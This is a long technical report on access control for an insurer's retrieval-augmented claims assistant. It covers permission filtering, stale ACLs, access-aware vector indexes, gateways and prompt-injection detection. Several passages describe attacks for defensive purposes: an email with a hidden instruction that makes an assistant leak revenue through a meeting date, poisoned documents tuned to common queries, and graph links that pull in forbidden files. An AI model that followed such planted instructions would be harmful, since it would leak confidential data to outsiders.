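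That is a poor result for confidential files. If the insurer's staff asked 1,000 questions a month that called for documents they may not read, about 90 would get through. Someone who wanted a particular file could also keep rephrasing the question. If each attempt had an independent 9% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten works would be about 60%.

An ordinary filter that matched the user's role against each document's label did better, with 91% accuracy and an F1 score of 93%. The gap is probably wider for private files. Some of the filter's failures occurred because the model answered from its own knowledge of a famous game, but no model has learned the insurer's fraud notes. Others occurred because the search missed the right document. Neither kind of failure involved the filter releasing a forbidden file, whereas ARBITER can misjudge the role itself.

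Lorenzo and colleagues concede that the gap may be unacceptable for classified documents and highly regulated finance. The way users word their questions is a problem for other model-based filters too. Liu and colleagues cite a confidentiality filter that caught only about 74% of cases when users didn't name the project they were asking about.

A label filter depends on correct labels. If someone marks the fraud note as open to all staff, the filter will release it every time. But an administrator can find and correct a wrong label, while nobody can list in advance the questions that ARBITER will get wrong.

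### Copied permissions, live checks and relationships

Suppose the insurer copies permissions from SharePoint at 2 a.m. every day. If the fraud team removes an investigator from the note's ACL at 9 a.m., she can search it through the index for another 17 hours. In the worst case, when the removal comes just after the copy, she keeps access for almost 24 hours.

The delay can be much longer if the copying is incomplete. Microsoft's preview feature detects permission changes to a file that has its own permission list, but it doesn't automatically detect changes that files inherit from a folder, library or site. Until an administrator requests a refresh, the index keeps using the old list, however often the copy runs.

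SharePoint itself has the most current permissions. Checking one million passages against it for every query would be impractical, but the assistant can use the copied permission lists to narrow the search, choose the ten best passages, and then check with SharePoint whether the handler may still read them. This takes ten checks per search, or fewer if several passages come from the same file. AWS's *Document-level access controls* describes this combination for SharePoint and reports that permission changes typically take effect within about two minutes. The checks can therefore shorten a delay of up to 24 hours to a couple of minutes. AWS's *Amazon Quick now supports document-level access controls for Google Drive knowledge bases* (2026) describes the same approach for Google Drive.

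The second check can only remove passages, so a handler who gained access to a file at nine still can't find it until the next copy. The old list excludes the file before the live check runs. This delay is inconvenient but doesn't expose any documents. The load on SharePoint matters more. If 2,000 staff each make 20 searches a day, the assistant will send it 400,000 checks. If SharePoint stops responding, AWS leaves out the affected documents, so the handler may wrongly conclude that no relevant document exists.

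OpenFGA, a relationship-based authorization system, stores facts such as "the fraud team can view the investigations folder" and "this note is in that folder", along with a rule that anyone who can view a folder can view its contents. It works out whether a user inherits access to a file when the assistant checks. If the folder holds 4,000 files of 30 passages each, removing a reader means deleting one fact, whereas an index that stores a copy of the access list with each passage has to update 120,000 passages.

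The assistant can search first and then use OpenFGA to check the returned passages, or it can use OpenFGA to list every document the handler may read and then search only those. The second method works well for a contractor who can read 40 documents but badly for a manager who can read 300,000. With either method, if the insurer manages permissions in SharePoint, it has to copy each change into OpenFGA, and a late copy again leaves the assistant using outdated permissions.

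| Method | When a removed reader loses access | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Nightly copy | Up to 24 hours later, or longer if the copy misses inherited changes | Old permissions stay in force |
| Copy plus live check | Within about two minutes in AWS's SharePoint service | Extra checks, and missing results if the source fails |
| Relationships | As soon as the authorization service has the change | Another set of permissions to keep in step with the source |

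Combining a copy with a live check is probably the best choice for the claims assistant. Some sources don't allow it, because AWS's live check needs a permission system it can query. For files in Amazon's basic storage service, the customer supplies the permissions in a separate file, so there is nothing more current to check. Microsoft also lets companies search SharePoint directly instead of copying its contents, and recommends this for those that need the full SharePoint permissions model.

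### Files that too many people can open

A permission filter that works perfectly will still release a file whose owner shared it too widely. Suppose someone in HR saved a salary spreadsheet in a folder open to all staff, and for years nobody opened it because nobody knew it was there. An assistant that searches by meaning can find it the first time an employee asks what managers earn, and the employee will pass the permission check.

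*Position* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft, cites a 2024 news report that customers of the company's Copilot assistant had found it could let them read HR documents and chief executives' emails. Companies that connect an assistant to old shared folders should expect similar exposure.

The remedy is to correct the permissions at the source, which takes time. The insurer could start with files open to all 2,000 staff and look for salaries, medical details and passwords. A language model is useful for this because a wrong guess takes a reviewer only a minute to correct and doesn't expose anything. The insurer can leave a suspicious file out of the index until an owner confirms who should read it.

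### Copies that lose their labels

The text an assistant generates from documents doesn't automatically have an ACL. Suppose an investigator asks whether a customer has made suspicious claims, and the assistant stores its answer to save time. If a handler asks the same question an hour later, she may receive the stored answer without a new search. The insurer can prevent this by recording which documents each answer used and checking that any new reader is allowed to see all of them.

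A summary may combine documents that different people are allowed to read. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (Liu, 2026) proposes that if the summary can't be split, it should be open only to people who may read every source. For example, if an assistant summarises a claims file open to 300 staff and a fraud note open to 15 people, and only the head of claims may read both, then only she may read the summary. Writing two separate summaries is better where possible. The paper would also let an authenticated person open a particular item to a wider audience, but that permission wouldn't extend to anything the agent later derives from the item.

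Liu designed these rules for an agent's long-term memory, where the agent could learn something in one conversation and wrongly use it in another. Each memory receives a label listing the people present when the agent recorded it, and the agent may use it in a later conversation only if everyone present is on the label. In a test with 10,000 generated conversation histories, no forbidden memory entered any of 200,000 model contexts. A search that ignored the labels exposed forbidden memories in 82% of its contexts.

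The zero result is unsurprising because the system excludes forbidden items by design. It depends on correct identities and a check on every route to the model. The more useful finding is that, with the labels, the agent's top five results included more of the relevant permitted memories than those of the unrestricted search, because forbidden memories no longer took up places.

Liu and colleagues' review describes research in which numerical representations of deleted passages stayed in the index until someone rebuilt it. Until then, an attacker with access to the index could turn them back into approximate text. An insurer that deletes a fraud note for legal reasons should therefore ask its supplier when the note's numerical representations will be removed.

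### Links that lead around the filter

Some assistants add a knowledge graph to the vector index. The graph links each passage to the people, companies and things it mentions, so the assistant can gather related facts from several documents. Suppose the handler's search returns a repair report she is allowed to read. The report mentions the plumber, and the graph links the plumber to the fraud note. If the assistant checks permissions only during the first search, it will follow those two links and add the note to the context, even though the handler isn't allowed to read it.

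*Retrieval Pivot Attacks in Hybrid RAG* (Thornton, 2026) measured how often hybrid retrieval returns forbidden items without any attacker. In an invented collection of 1,000 company documents, about 95% of 500 queries returned at least one. The rate was about 70% on 50,000 Enron emails and 8.5% on companies' SEC filings, where documents had fewer names in common. Vector search alone returned no forbidden items.

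Checking permissions again at each link reduced the measured leakage to zero in all three collections. In Thornton's tests, it stayed at zero with up to 5% of the labels wrong, though Liu and colleagues warn that such defences remain vulnerable when 5% to 10% of labels are wrong.

The graph's entries also need protection, because a link between a customer and the words "fraud inquiry" reveals sensitive information even if the note's text stays hidden. *Exposing Privacy Risks in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) found that graph systems may leak less of the original text but are much more vulnerable to attacks that extract names and relationships.

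Databases need their own checks because they have no passages to label. The claims assistant can query the policy system, where a question such as "how many of this customer's claims are under investigation?" produces a number that no document contains. Ahmed (2026), in *Beyond Document Retrieval*, recommends checking the customer, the type of data and the individual fields before the query runs. In a small synthetic test of 21 questions, an agent without these checks broke the access policy seven times, while one with them never did. When a handler is allowed to see only part of the answer, the assistant should state that the answer is incomplete or refuse, because a total that silently omits the fraud team's claims would be wrong.

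### Permission to read is not a reason to trust

An access control list (ACL) specifies who may read a document but not whether its contents are safe. If an employee is allowed to read a plumber's invoice, the permission filter will pass it to the model along with any instructions hidden in it. An attacker who can add a page to a shared folder can write it to match common questions, so that searches return it repeatedly.

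Researchers have studied attacks that take place before retrieval far more than defences against them. Of the 135 studies reviewed in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 42 were mainly about planting malicious content before retrieval, and only four were mainly about defences that protect the document collection itself.

Write access therefore matters as well as read access. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends restricting who can add documents to the index and recording where each passage came from. The insurer can't stop accepting invoices from strangers, but it can keep those invoices out of the index that answers questions about company policy. Detectors may catch some of the injected instructions that still get through.

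### Checking everyone who will receive the reply

Many of the assistant's replies go to someone other than the person who asked. Bhatt and colleagues show how an outsider can exploit this. Bob emails Alice to suggest a meeting and hides an instruction telling her email assistant to look up Project X's revenue in millions and propose that number as the day of the month. When Alice asks for a draft reply, the assistant searches with her permissions, finds a revenue of $7 million and suggests 7 May. The draft looks innocent, so she sends it, and Bob learns the revenue from the date.

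Every check on Alice passed because she was allowed to read the revenue file. A filter on outgoing text would have to detect that an ordinary date contained a secret. Bhatt and colleagues add that the attack would also work against CaMeL, a system that separates planning from reading untrusted documents.

With participant-aware access control, the system checks that everyone who will receive the reply is allowed to read a document before adding it to the model's context. If Alice uses the assistant to email Bob, who isn't allowed to read the revenue file, the assistant either leaves the file out or asks Alice for explicit consent. If it sends emails without her review, it has to leave the file out. If Alice copies Charlie into the conversation, the system checks his permissions too, and in a shared document, it checks the permissions of everyone with read access.

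The consent request has to name the file, for example, "Use the Project X revenue file in your reply to Bob?" That question would expose the trick to Alice. If she sees only the finished draft, she will approve the 7 May date as before.

Document permissions also apply in workplace chat, where several people may read an agent's answer. *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience* (Kolhe, 2026) gives the example of a finance chief's agent that reveals executive pay in a channel that includes junior analysts. The paper proposes that the agent use only information that every recipient may read. In a channel with 40 members, one new trainee could therefore make the agent much less useful to the other 39, who may be tempted to give the trainee more access than she needs.

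Outsiders are the difficult case for the insurer. A customer has no SharePoint account and isn't on any ACL, so the rule, taken literally, would stop the assistant from using her own policy in a letter to her. The insurer would have to record what each outsider may receive, such as the policy and earlier letters for a customer, or the repair order for a plumber. This is considerable work, but without it the assistant has no permissions to check before it writes to a stranger, and reading correspondence from strangers is a large part of its job.

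### Permissions for fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller set of documents, such as the insurer's own files. This changes the model's weights and leaves no separate passages to filter. If the files include the fraud notes, the model may repeat or paraphrase them to anyone who uses it.

Bhatt and colleagues therefore extend the rule to training. A person may use a fine-tuned model only if they are allowed to read every document in its training data, so one forbidden file among 9,000 is enough to exclude them. The researchers consider softer protections, such as removing personal details or adding noise during training, but conclude that none guarantees safety without unacceptable drawbacks. Business secrets are often spread across many records, and adding enough noise to hide them all would ruin the model.

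The insurer then has to choose a set of documents and a set of staff who may all read every one of them. This can be drawn as a diagram with documents on one side, staff on the other, and a line between each document and each person who may read it. A group of documents and a group of people with every possible line between them is called a biclique. The insurer may train a model on the documents in any biclique and offer it to the people in that biclique.

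Suppose an insurer's 2,000 staff may all read 6,000 documents, and its 300 claims staff may read another 3,000. A company-wide model limited to the shared documents has 6,000 × 2,000 = 12 million permitted pairs of document and reader, while a model for claims staff has 9,000 × 300 = 2.7 million. The company-wide model scores much higher by that measure. But the claims model may be worth far more to the insurer if the shared documents are mostly holiday rules and office notices, while the extra 3,000 explain how to settle claims.

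If an administrator names the users first, the choice of documents is easy, because a program can go through the ACLs once and keep each document that all of those users may read. Finding the biclique with the most pairs is much harder, and no known method is fast in every case. Bhatt and colleagues use a shortcut with four steps:

1. Take each distinct ACL as a possible group of users.
2. Collect every document that the whole group may read.
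3. Add anyone else who may read all of those documents.
4. Discard results with too few users or documents, and choose the one with the most pairs.

This works well when a company has many documents but few distinct ACLs, as most companies do. Microsoft offers a version of it in Copilot Tuning, a product for fine-tuning models on a company's own data. The insurer can set its priorities through the minimum sizes in the last step. If it requires at least 8,000 documents, the company-wide option is ruled out and the claims model is chosen. Before it starts, the insurer should replace each group with a list of its members, because a program that compares only group names may not detect that "all staff" includes "claims staff".

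A fine-tuned model can still use retrieval, but everyone in the conversation must then be cleared for both the training documents and the retrieved ones. The claims team's model would break this rule by drafting a reply to a plumber, who isn't cleared to read the 9,000 documents. Bhatt and colleagues would have the assistant switch to a general model for that reply.

Permissions also change after training. If the owner of one of the 9,000 documents restricts it to 50 of the claims staff, the other 250 must stop using the model until the insurer retrains it without that document. In the index, the insurer only has to update that document's access list. Bhatt and colleagues leave ACLs that change or are incorrect to future work. *Privacy Conductor* mentions training a separate add-on to the model for each group of readers, so that a change in one group's documents need not affect the others.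 For most companies, it is simpler to fine-tune only on material whose permissions rarely change, such as claims manuals, and to leave fraud notes in the index.

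## What permission filtering costs in vector search

A permission filter can slow the claims assistant's searches and make them miss passages the handler is allowed to read. Both problems arise because a vector index saves time by skipping most of the million passages.

### How the index finds close passages

The simplest search compares the query's list of numbers with every passage's list and keeps the ten closest. It always finds the right ten, but searching a million passages takes a million comparisons. Approximate nearest-neighbour search examines only a small part of the index and occasionally misses some of the closest passages. Recall is the share of the true closest passages that a search finds, so a search that finds nine of the ten has 90% recall.

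Hierarchical Navigable Small World (HNSW) is one of the most widely used methods. It builds a layered graph by linking each passage to a few others, often 16, that have similar numbers. The bottom layer contains every passage, and each higher layer contains a smaller random sample joined by longer links. A search for "water damage" starts in the top layer and keeps moving to a linked passage closer to the query. When no link leads closer, the search drops down a layer and continues from there.

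In the bottom layer, the search keeps a list of the best candidates so far. It examines the neighbours of each one and adds any that are close enough. With a longer list, the search finds more of the true nearest passages but takes more time. *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra, 2026) gives a typical length of five to ten times the number of results, so a search for ten passages might keep 100 candidates.

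They also timed HNSW searches on one machine and fitted a formula, in which *n* is the number of passages in the index and *c* is the number of candidates:

cost = 0.0821 log₂ *n* + 0.1159 *c* + 2.311

Index size has little effect on how much work a search takes. Going from 20,000 passages to a million adds about 3% to the work of a 100-candidate search, while doubling the candidates to 200 adds about 75%.

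### Why filtering afterwards loses results

Suppose a role can read 2% of the insurer's million passages, or 20,000, and that permission is unrelated to relevance. Each of the ten closest passages then has a 98% chance of being forbidden. The chance that all ten are forbidden is 0.98 to the tenth power, or about 82%. If the assistant finds the closest ten and then applies the filter, it will usually have nothing left, even if the answer is in the 20,000 passages the role can read.

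The search therefore has to consider more passages. Han and colleagues define an inflation factor as the number of passages in the index divided by the number the role may read, rounded up. Here it is 1,000,000 / 20,000 = 50. The assistant needs the 500 closest passages to expect ten readable ones, and the candidate list has to grow from 100 to 5,000 to find those 500 reliably. By the formula above, this search takes about 38 times as much work as an ordinary one.

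Some databases may not allow a list that long. *HONEYBEE* (Zhong, Lentz and colleagues, 2026) gives 1,000 as a typical upper limit in databases such as pgvector, which adds vector search to PostgreSQL. With 1,000 candidates, the role that can read 2% of the index would still find about 20 readable passages on average, and a role that can read only 0.1% would find about one.

The factor of 50 assumes that passages a user may read are as common among the closest matches as in the whole collection. A household claims handler mostly asks about household claims, so she may read most of the closest passages, and a shorter list is enough. But if she asks whether a customer has a history of fraud, the closest 8,000 passages might all be investigators' notes that she may not read, and a list of 5,000 could contain none that she may.

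Han and colleagues varied how many of the queries resembled data a role could read. When the queries came from outside that data, recall on a single shared index fell to 90–93%. Most of their other tests used only queries drawn from readable data, which is the easier case.

### Filtering before, during or after the search

Filtering before the search means listing the passages the role may read and comparing the query with each one. This finds exactly the right ten. For the 2% role, it is probably also faster than the inflated graph search, because a scan needs 20,000 comparisons, while a graph search with 5,000 candidates and 16 links each could need up to 80,000. For a manager who may read 600,000 passages, the graph search is much better, because a scan needs 600,000 comparisons and the graph search's inflation factor is only two.

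Filtering during the search means checking permissions while moving through the graph. If the search skips forbidden passages, it may miss readable ones that it can reach only through them. ACORN, a modified form of HNSW, compensates by giving the search more links to follow. Speed figures for filtered search mean little without recall, as Han and colleagues' test of two ACORN versions on a million image vectors shows. The lighter version answered 2,118 queries a second, but its recall was below 40%. The other version, which made each list of links 12 times as long, answered 1,290 queries a second with a recall of 94% to 97%.

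Filtering after the search suits roles with broad access, because most of what the search finds survives the filter.

### Trading storage for speed

A separate index for each role avoids inflation, but a passage open to 30 roles is stored 30 times. Storage amplification measures this duplication as the number of passages stored across all indexes divided by the number of distinct passages. Query amplification is the average work a search takes divided by the work it would take on an index that contains only readable passages. A single shared index has a storage amplification of one and a high query amplification, while separate indexes have the reverse.

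Partial duplication falls in between. Suppose three teams at the insurer share 100,000 passages, some open to one team and others to two or all three. Separate indexes for the teams would hold 150,000 passages in total, a storage amplification of 1.5.

The insurer could instead group the passages by exactly which teams may read them, and index each group once. The claims team would then search four groups for every question. Copying two shared groups of 10,000 passages into other groups that the claims team reads would cut this to two searches but raise storage amplification to 1.2. Merging the groups would need no extra storage, but the complaints team would have to search past 20,000 passages it may not read.

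This example follows one by Han and colleagues but corrects the total from 10,000 vectors to 100,000. Several of the groups contain 10,000 vectors each, and a total of 100,000 fits the paper's storage figures of 1.5 and 1.2.

### HoneyBee: splitting the index by role

HoneyBee, a system by Zhong and colleagues, starts with one index for everyone. It repeatedly takes the largest index and moves one or more roles into a new one, copying any passages that both indexes need. At each step it chooses the move that saves the most search time for the memory used, and it stops when it reaches a memory limit. All the documents for a role stay together in one index, so a user with one role needs only one search. HoneyBee still filters the results by permission.

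The HoneyBee paper applied generated permissions for 1,000 users and 100 roles to Wikipedia text and image vectors. Its main baseline was PostgreSQL's row-level security, which searches one shared index and then removes rows the user may not read. HoneyBee performed best when permissions were arranged like an organisation chart, where each user had one role and could read 3.6% of the data on average. For ten results at 95% recall, it was up to six times as fast as the baseline and used 1.4 times the memory. A separate index for each role used 3.5 times the baseline's memory and was only slightly faster than HoneyBee.

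The paper's headline figure is larger, at 13.5 times the speed for 1.24 times the memory, but it applies to searches for 100 results, which required more than 3,000 candidates from the shared index. For an assistant that gives its model ten passages, the gain should be closer to sixfold.

Other permission patterns produced much smaller gains. With documents assigned to roles at random, HoneyBee used 1.9 times the baseline's memory and was only 1.3 times as fast. When users had up to nine roles each and could read 28.5% of the data on average, a separate index for each role used seven times the memory of the shared index but was no faster. An index for each combination of roles was faster, but it used 408 times the memory.

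### VEDA and EffVEDA: copying and merging smaller groups

Han and colleagues' two systems, VEDA and EffVEDA, use the copying and merging described above. They group passages by the exact set of roles that may read them, make the most useful copies within a storage limit, and then merge groups where that lowers the average work per search. Groups of fewer than about 3,000 passages get no graph, because scanning them is faster. EffVEDA takes shortcuts and considers fewer possible copies and merges than VEDA. With 10% extra storage on a million vectors, VEDA took 709 seconds to build its indexes and EffVEDA took 39.

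Their search method also avoids much of the inflation. The assistant first searches the indexes that contain only readable passages. Its tenth-best result might, for example, be at distance 0.30 from the query. It then runs an ordinary 100-candidate search on an index that also contains forbidden passages. If the tenth-closest passage in that index is farther away than 0.30, nothing else in the index is likely to improve the answer, and the assistant can skip the long search. In the tests, it skipped at least 68% of the long searches.

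The table gives average speeds for queries from users with one role, with storage amplification limited to 1.1. SIEVE, the other baseline, uses a record of past queries to choose which indexes to build.

| Dataset | Vectors | Roles | Storage for one index per role | VEDA against SIEVE | VEDA against HoneyBee | EffVEDA against HoneyBee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIFT-1M (images) | 1,000,000 | 82 | 11.4 times | 2.2 times as fast | 13.2 times | 12.6 times |
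| PAPER (text) | 2,029,997 | 87 | 5.3 times | 5.6 times | 42.6 times | 32.6 times |
| Amazon book reviews | 212,404 | 64 | 15.1 times | 2.6 times | 8.7 times | 8.5 times |

With 100 candidates on the image data, VEDA answered 2,024 queries a second, compared with 24 for one shared index and 5,766 for an ideal index containing only readable data. VEDA therefore ran at about a third of the ideal speed and used 10% more storage.

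The comparison with HoneyBee probably overstates VEDA's advantage. VEDA's lead was largest at small storage limits, and the limit of 1.1 used in the comparison is below the 1.24 to 1.4 at which Zhong and colleagues reported HoneyBee's best results. Each team also generated its own permissions instead of using a real company's. Staff with several roles are a harder test for VEDA. When Han and colleagues drew role combinations evenly, VEDA lost almost all of its advantage over SIEVE, answering 2,065 queries a second to SIEVE's 1,984. For those tests, they kept an extra index of the whole dataset and used it for anyone who could read more than 80% of the data.

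### Missing passages and leaked passages

Poor recall, where a search misses relevant documents that the handler is allowed to read, is a separate problem from a security failure, where it returns documents she isn't allowed to read. A search can have perfect recall and still leak, or it can block every forbidden passage and still miss the permitted one that answers the question.

Poor recall can do harm, such as when the assistant misses a policy amendment and tells a customer that she has no cover. Handlers who keep getting empty answers may also ask for broader access than they need. The insurer can still choose to accept 95% recall in exchange for speed, but it can't accept a permission filter that fails on 1% of searches, because at 40,000 searches a day that filter would release forbidden text 400 times.

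The insurer needs separate tests for recall and leaks. To measure recall, it can scan everything a role may read, find the ten passages closest to a query, and count how many of them the index returns. It should do this separately for each role, because a good average can hide near-zero recall for a role with narrow access. To test for leaks, it can check every returned passage against the role's permissions and treat even one forbidden passage as a fault.

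Some leaks come from features that don't work together. AWS warns that customers can't use fine-grained access control with vector search in DynamoDB, one of its databases. An insurer that relied on this access control to protect individual records would need another way to filter its search results.

Copies can expose a fraud note if a permission change reaches them late, because VEDA doesn't filter results from an index that should contain only passages the user may read. The insurer therefore still needs the live permission check on the final ten passages, whichever layout it uses.

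### Choosing a layout

How often permissions change matters as much as speed. With one shared index, the insurer updates a passage's permissions in one place, but with several copies it must update every copy. Ingber and Liberty (2025) note in *Accurate and Efficient Metadata Filtering in Pinecone's Serverless Vector Database* that such labels may change independently of the vector index, though the filter must still be accurate when someone searches.

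HoneyBee handles staff changes well, because moving someone to another role changes only a small table listing which indexes to search for each user. It handles new roles less well, and after six were added, its searches were slower than they would have been after a full rebuild. Han and colleagues outline how VEDA could absorb permission changes but leave continuous updating to future work.

| Situation | Sensible starting point | Reason |
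|---|---|---|
| Most users may read over 80% of the passages | One shared index, filtered after the search | The inflation factor is at most two |
| A role may read only a few thousand passages | Scan those passages directly | Exact results, and often faster than a graph |
| A few stable roles with little overlap | One index per role | Fast searches with little duplication |
| Dozens of stable roles with narrow access and much overlap | Partial duplication, as in HoneyBee or EffVEDA | Most of the speed for much less storage |
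| Many roles per user, or permissions with no clear pattern | One shared index, filtered during the search | Splitting by role gains little |
| Permissions on individual documents change daily | One shared index with labels that are easy to update | Only one copy to correct |

Speed is unlikely to determine the insurer's choice of index. Its 40,000 daily searches average about 1.4 a second over an eight-hour day, and even the slow shared index in Han and colleagues' test handled 24 a second on a dataset of the same size. Poor recall for narrow roles would be a better reason to move away from a shared index. The insurer could start with one index, directly scan the readable passages for any role that can read less than about 2% of the total, and add copies only for roles whose searches still miss too many relevant passages.

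## Placing gateways between applications, models and tools

Once the claims assistant has found its passages, it sends them to a model, and it may call the payments service depending on the model's output. A gateway applies one policy to this traffic on a route that all 40 of the insurer's agents share. If the insurer built the checks into each agent instead, the teams responsible would probably build them differently.

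A model gateway receives each prompt from an application and either blocks it or routes it to a model and returns the reply. A tool gateway receives requests for actions, such as "pay $1,800 to this supplier", and either blocks them or forwards them to the service that would carry them out. One product may do both jobs. LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that many companies run themselves, has separate parts for models, MCP tools and agents. With only a model gateway, the insurer could inspect every prompt but could not stop a payment, because the assistant calls the payments service over a different connection.

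### One claims request through both gateways

A handler asks the assistant to pay the plumber's invoice. The assistant sends its context, its own credential and the handler's identity to the model gateway. The gateway checks the credential and confirms that the assistant may use language models.

The gateway then chooses a model. A fixed list might restrict claims with medical details to two providers whose contracts cover such data. Within that list, the gateway can use a classifier to choose. *LiteLLM導入分類器強化請求路由 甲骨文雲生成式AI應用效益提升* (林, 2026) describes a small classifier for LiteLLM that estimates how likely each of eight groups of models is to answer well, then picks the cheapest group above a quality threshold. It takes 79 milliseconds on average. The insurer can tolerate a wrong estimate that wastes money or produces a poor answer, but it should not let a classifier decide which providers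 may receive medical details.

Next, the gateway checks the spending limit. It keeps the provider's real key and gives each agent a "virtual" key with its own budget and rate limit. If the assistant has a model budget of $300 a day, the gateway refuses further calls once that is spent. This stops an agent stuck in a loop and limits what a thief can do with a stolen virtual key. The gateway cannot calculate the exact cost of a call until the reply is complete, so it has to reserve an estimate or accept a small overrun.

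Before the prompt leaves the company, the gateway checks it for sensitive data. A simple program can find payment card numbers by their length and check digit. About one in ten random 16-digit numbers also passes that test, so the program will sometimes mistake a long claim number for a card number. Names and diagnoses have no such format, so finding them takes a statistical model.

The model replies with a payment request, which the assistant sends to the tool gateway. The gateway checks that the assistant may call the payments service, that $1,800 is within the approved repair estimate, and that the payee is the verified supplier on the claim. It then gets a short-lived token for the payments service and forwards the request with it, so the assistant never holds the token.

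The payments service's response returns through the tool gateway, which removes any credentials and may scan the text for prompt injection. The gateway would have run the same scan earlier, when the assistant fetched the invoice, and that scan was more useful because a stranger wrote the invoice. The assistant's final answer passes through the model gateway, which can check it for data the handler isn't allowed to see.

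| Decision | Basis | A typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Who is calling | Fixed rule | Accepts a stolen credential |
| Which providers may receive the data | Fixed rule | Uses an outdated list |
| Which permitted model suits the request | Statistical guess | Sends a hard claim to a weak model |
| Whether any budget is left | Fixed rule | Allows a small overrun |
| Whether the text has a card number | Fixed rule | Flags a claim number |
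| Whether the text has medical details | Statistical guess | Misses a misspelled diagnosis |
| Whether to allow this tool, amount and payee | Fixed rule | Allows a false invoice that fits the limits |
| Whether the text has a hidden instruction | Statistical guess | Blocks an ordinary invoice, or misses an attack |

A payment should never depend on a statistical check alone, because such a check can fail on any request without warning, whereas an administrator can find and correct a bad fixed rule.

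Okta's Agent Gateway, launched in September 2026, is an example of inline authorization. It sits on the route and decides whether to allow each action as the agent attempts it. According to SC Media, the gateway has its own MCP server that can stand in for others. Okta says that when an agent calls a tool, the gateway validates the agent and the user behind it, checks the policies for that agent and supplies a short-lived credential. Okta's *The AI security blind spot in your enterprise* contrasts this with gateways that only route tool calls. This is a sales argument, but it is fair, because a gateway that can't identify the handler making a request can't apply her personal payment limit.

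Okta's product president, Ric Smith, said in an interview that companies have to monitor both the conversation going into a model and the actions coming out of it. Anthony (2026), in *Agent gateway lets Okta police AI agent runtime actions*, reports that Okta plans to add intent-based authorization for agents in 2027, and that how narrowly to set permissions without blocking legitimate work is still an open research question. These statements describe the gateway's design, not how many harmful actions it stops.

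### Central, in the application, or at the service

A company can put the same check in three places, and each has a different weakness.

| | Central gateway | Inside each application | At the protected service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Every agent that sends its traffic through the gateway | One application | Everyone who calls that service, including intruders |
| Delay | An extra network step, plus any scanning | Usually the least | Little, for simple rules |
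| Context | The request, the agent and the user | The whole conversation and the source of each piece of text | The account, the payee and past payments |
| Ease of bypass | Easy, unless the company closes the other routes | Easy for anyone who controls the application's code | Hard, because the request has to arrive there |

Posta, Pathan and Kobler, in *Agentgateway now supports ID-JAG and MCP Enterprise Managed Auth*, argue for the central option, at least for exchanging tokens. They call this work "protocol machinery, not application logic" and say that building it into every agent is expensive and fragile. Their open-source gateway obtains the tokens for applications that have no token exchange code of their own. Posta and Kobler work for Solo.io and Pathan for Okta, so they have a stake in gateways, but few claims teams would want to maintain that code themselves.

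Other checks work badly at a gateway. ToolFence, for example, blocks a payment if the account number did not come from the bill the user named. A gateway that receives only the finished payment request cannot determine where the number came from unless the assistant reports it, and a compromised assistant could report a false source. Gateway checks also add delay. If the assistant calls a model six times per claim, a 79-millisecond classifier adds about half a second, which a handler at a desk won't notice but a customer on the phone might.

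The payments service should enforce payment limits itself, even if the tool gateway checks them first. The gateway is the better place for limits that apply across many agents, such as total spending on models or the list of approved providers.

### Closing the routes round a gateway

Network rules can stop agents from bypassing the gateways. For example, a developer who finds the model gateway slow might point her test agent straight at the model provider. The insurer's firewall prevents this by blocking connections from the agents' machines to outside model providers and allowing only the gateway to make them. Similarly, the payments service accepts agents' requests only when they come from the tool gateway.

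The second barrier is to keep the provider's key only in the gateway. The developer's direct request then fails even if a misconfigured firewall lets it through, because she has no key to send with it. Leaving an old API key in the agent's settings for emergencies would remove this barrier.

The insurer needs both the firewall and control of the keys. A developer could open her own account with the provider on a credit card and get a key the insurer doesn't control, but the firewall would still block the connection from the agents' machines. The firewall rules don't apply on a home network, but an agent running on a laptop there would still fail because it lacks the company's key. Neither barrier stops an employee from pasting a claims file into a personal chatbot account on her own phone. Some AI features share addresses with the email software they belong to, so the firewall can't block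 those features without also blocking email.

Traffic from products that run on a supplier's machines is even harder to route through a gateway. One of the insurer's 40 agents came with a claims product it bought. If the supplier hosts that product, the agent sends its prompts from the supplier's cloud to the supplier's chosen model provider without crossing the insurer's network. Okta says companies buy, rather than build, 76% of AI applications. Okta sells a remedy, so it has an interest in a high figure, but even a much lower share would leave a lot of traffic outside the customer's gateway.

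The insurer can still control the point where the product connects to the insurer's systems. If the product needs to look up policies, the insurer can give it the address of the tool gateway and a narrow credential that works only there. Okta says its gateway suits this use because it requires no change to the agent's code. The gateway would not cover the prompts or anything the product does with claims data the supplier already holds. For those, the insurer depends on its contract and whatever settings and logs the supplier offers.

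### Why most alerts are false alarms

A gateway is a convenient place for a prompt injection detector because all the text passes through it, but the volume of traffic makes the detector's alerts hard to use. Suppose the insurer's gateways handle one million requests, of which 100 contain an attack. A detector that catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of other requests would produce 95 correct alerts and 9,999 false ones.

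| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless requests | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alerts (0.94%) are real attacks. Harmless requests outnumber attacks by 9,999 to one, so flagging even 1% of them produces far more false alerts than real ones. At five minutes per alert, the team will spend about 840 hours to find 95 attacks. If the gateway blocks flagged requests automatically, it will stop 9,999 legitimate requests.

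A better detection rate would hardly help, because a detector that caught every attack would add only five true alerts. Reducing the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% would leave about 100 false alarms, and roughly half of all alerts would then be real. The insurer can also change where it uses the detector. If attackers wrote 1% of some stream of text, such as attachments from unknown senders, the original detector would raise 9,500 true alerts and 9,900 false ones per million items. Scanning that stream closely makes more sense than scanning everything.

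### What independent tests of detectors found

Published scores often come from the detectors' own developers. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Zhuowen Liu, 2026) independently tested 15 detectors on the text that agents' tools return. Liu replayed the correct tool calls from two sets of simulated agent tasks without running a model, so every result was certain to be harmless. This gave 339 results from 97 AgentDojo tasks and 1,533 from τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. Liu then planted published attacks in the data and replayed the calls, which produced 432 attacked results for the main AgentDojo test and 584 for τ-bench. A third test, BIPIA, has 2,435 samples with attacks hidden in emails, tables and programming answers, and 1,200 harmless samples.

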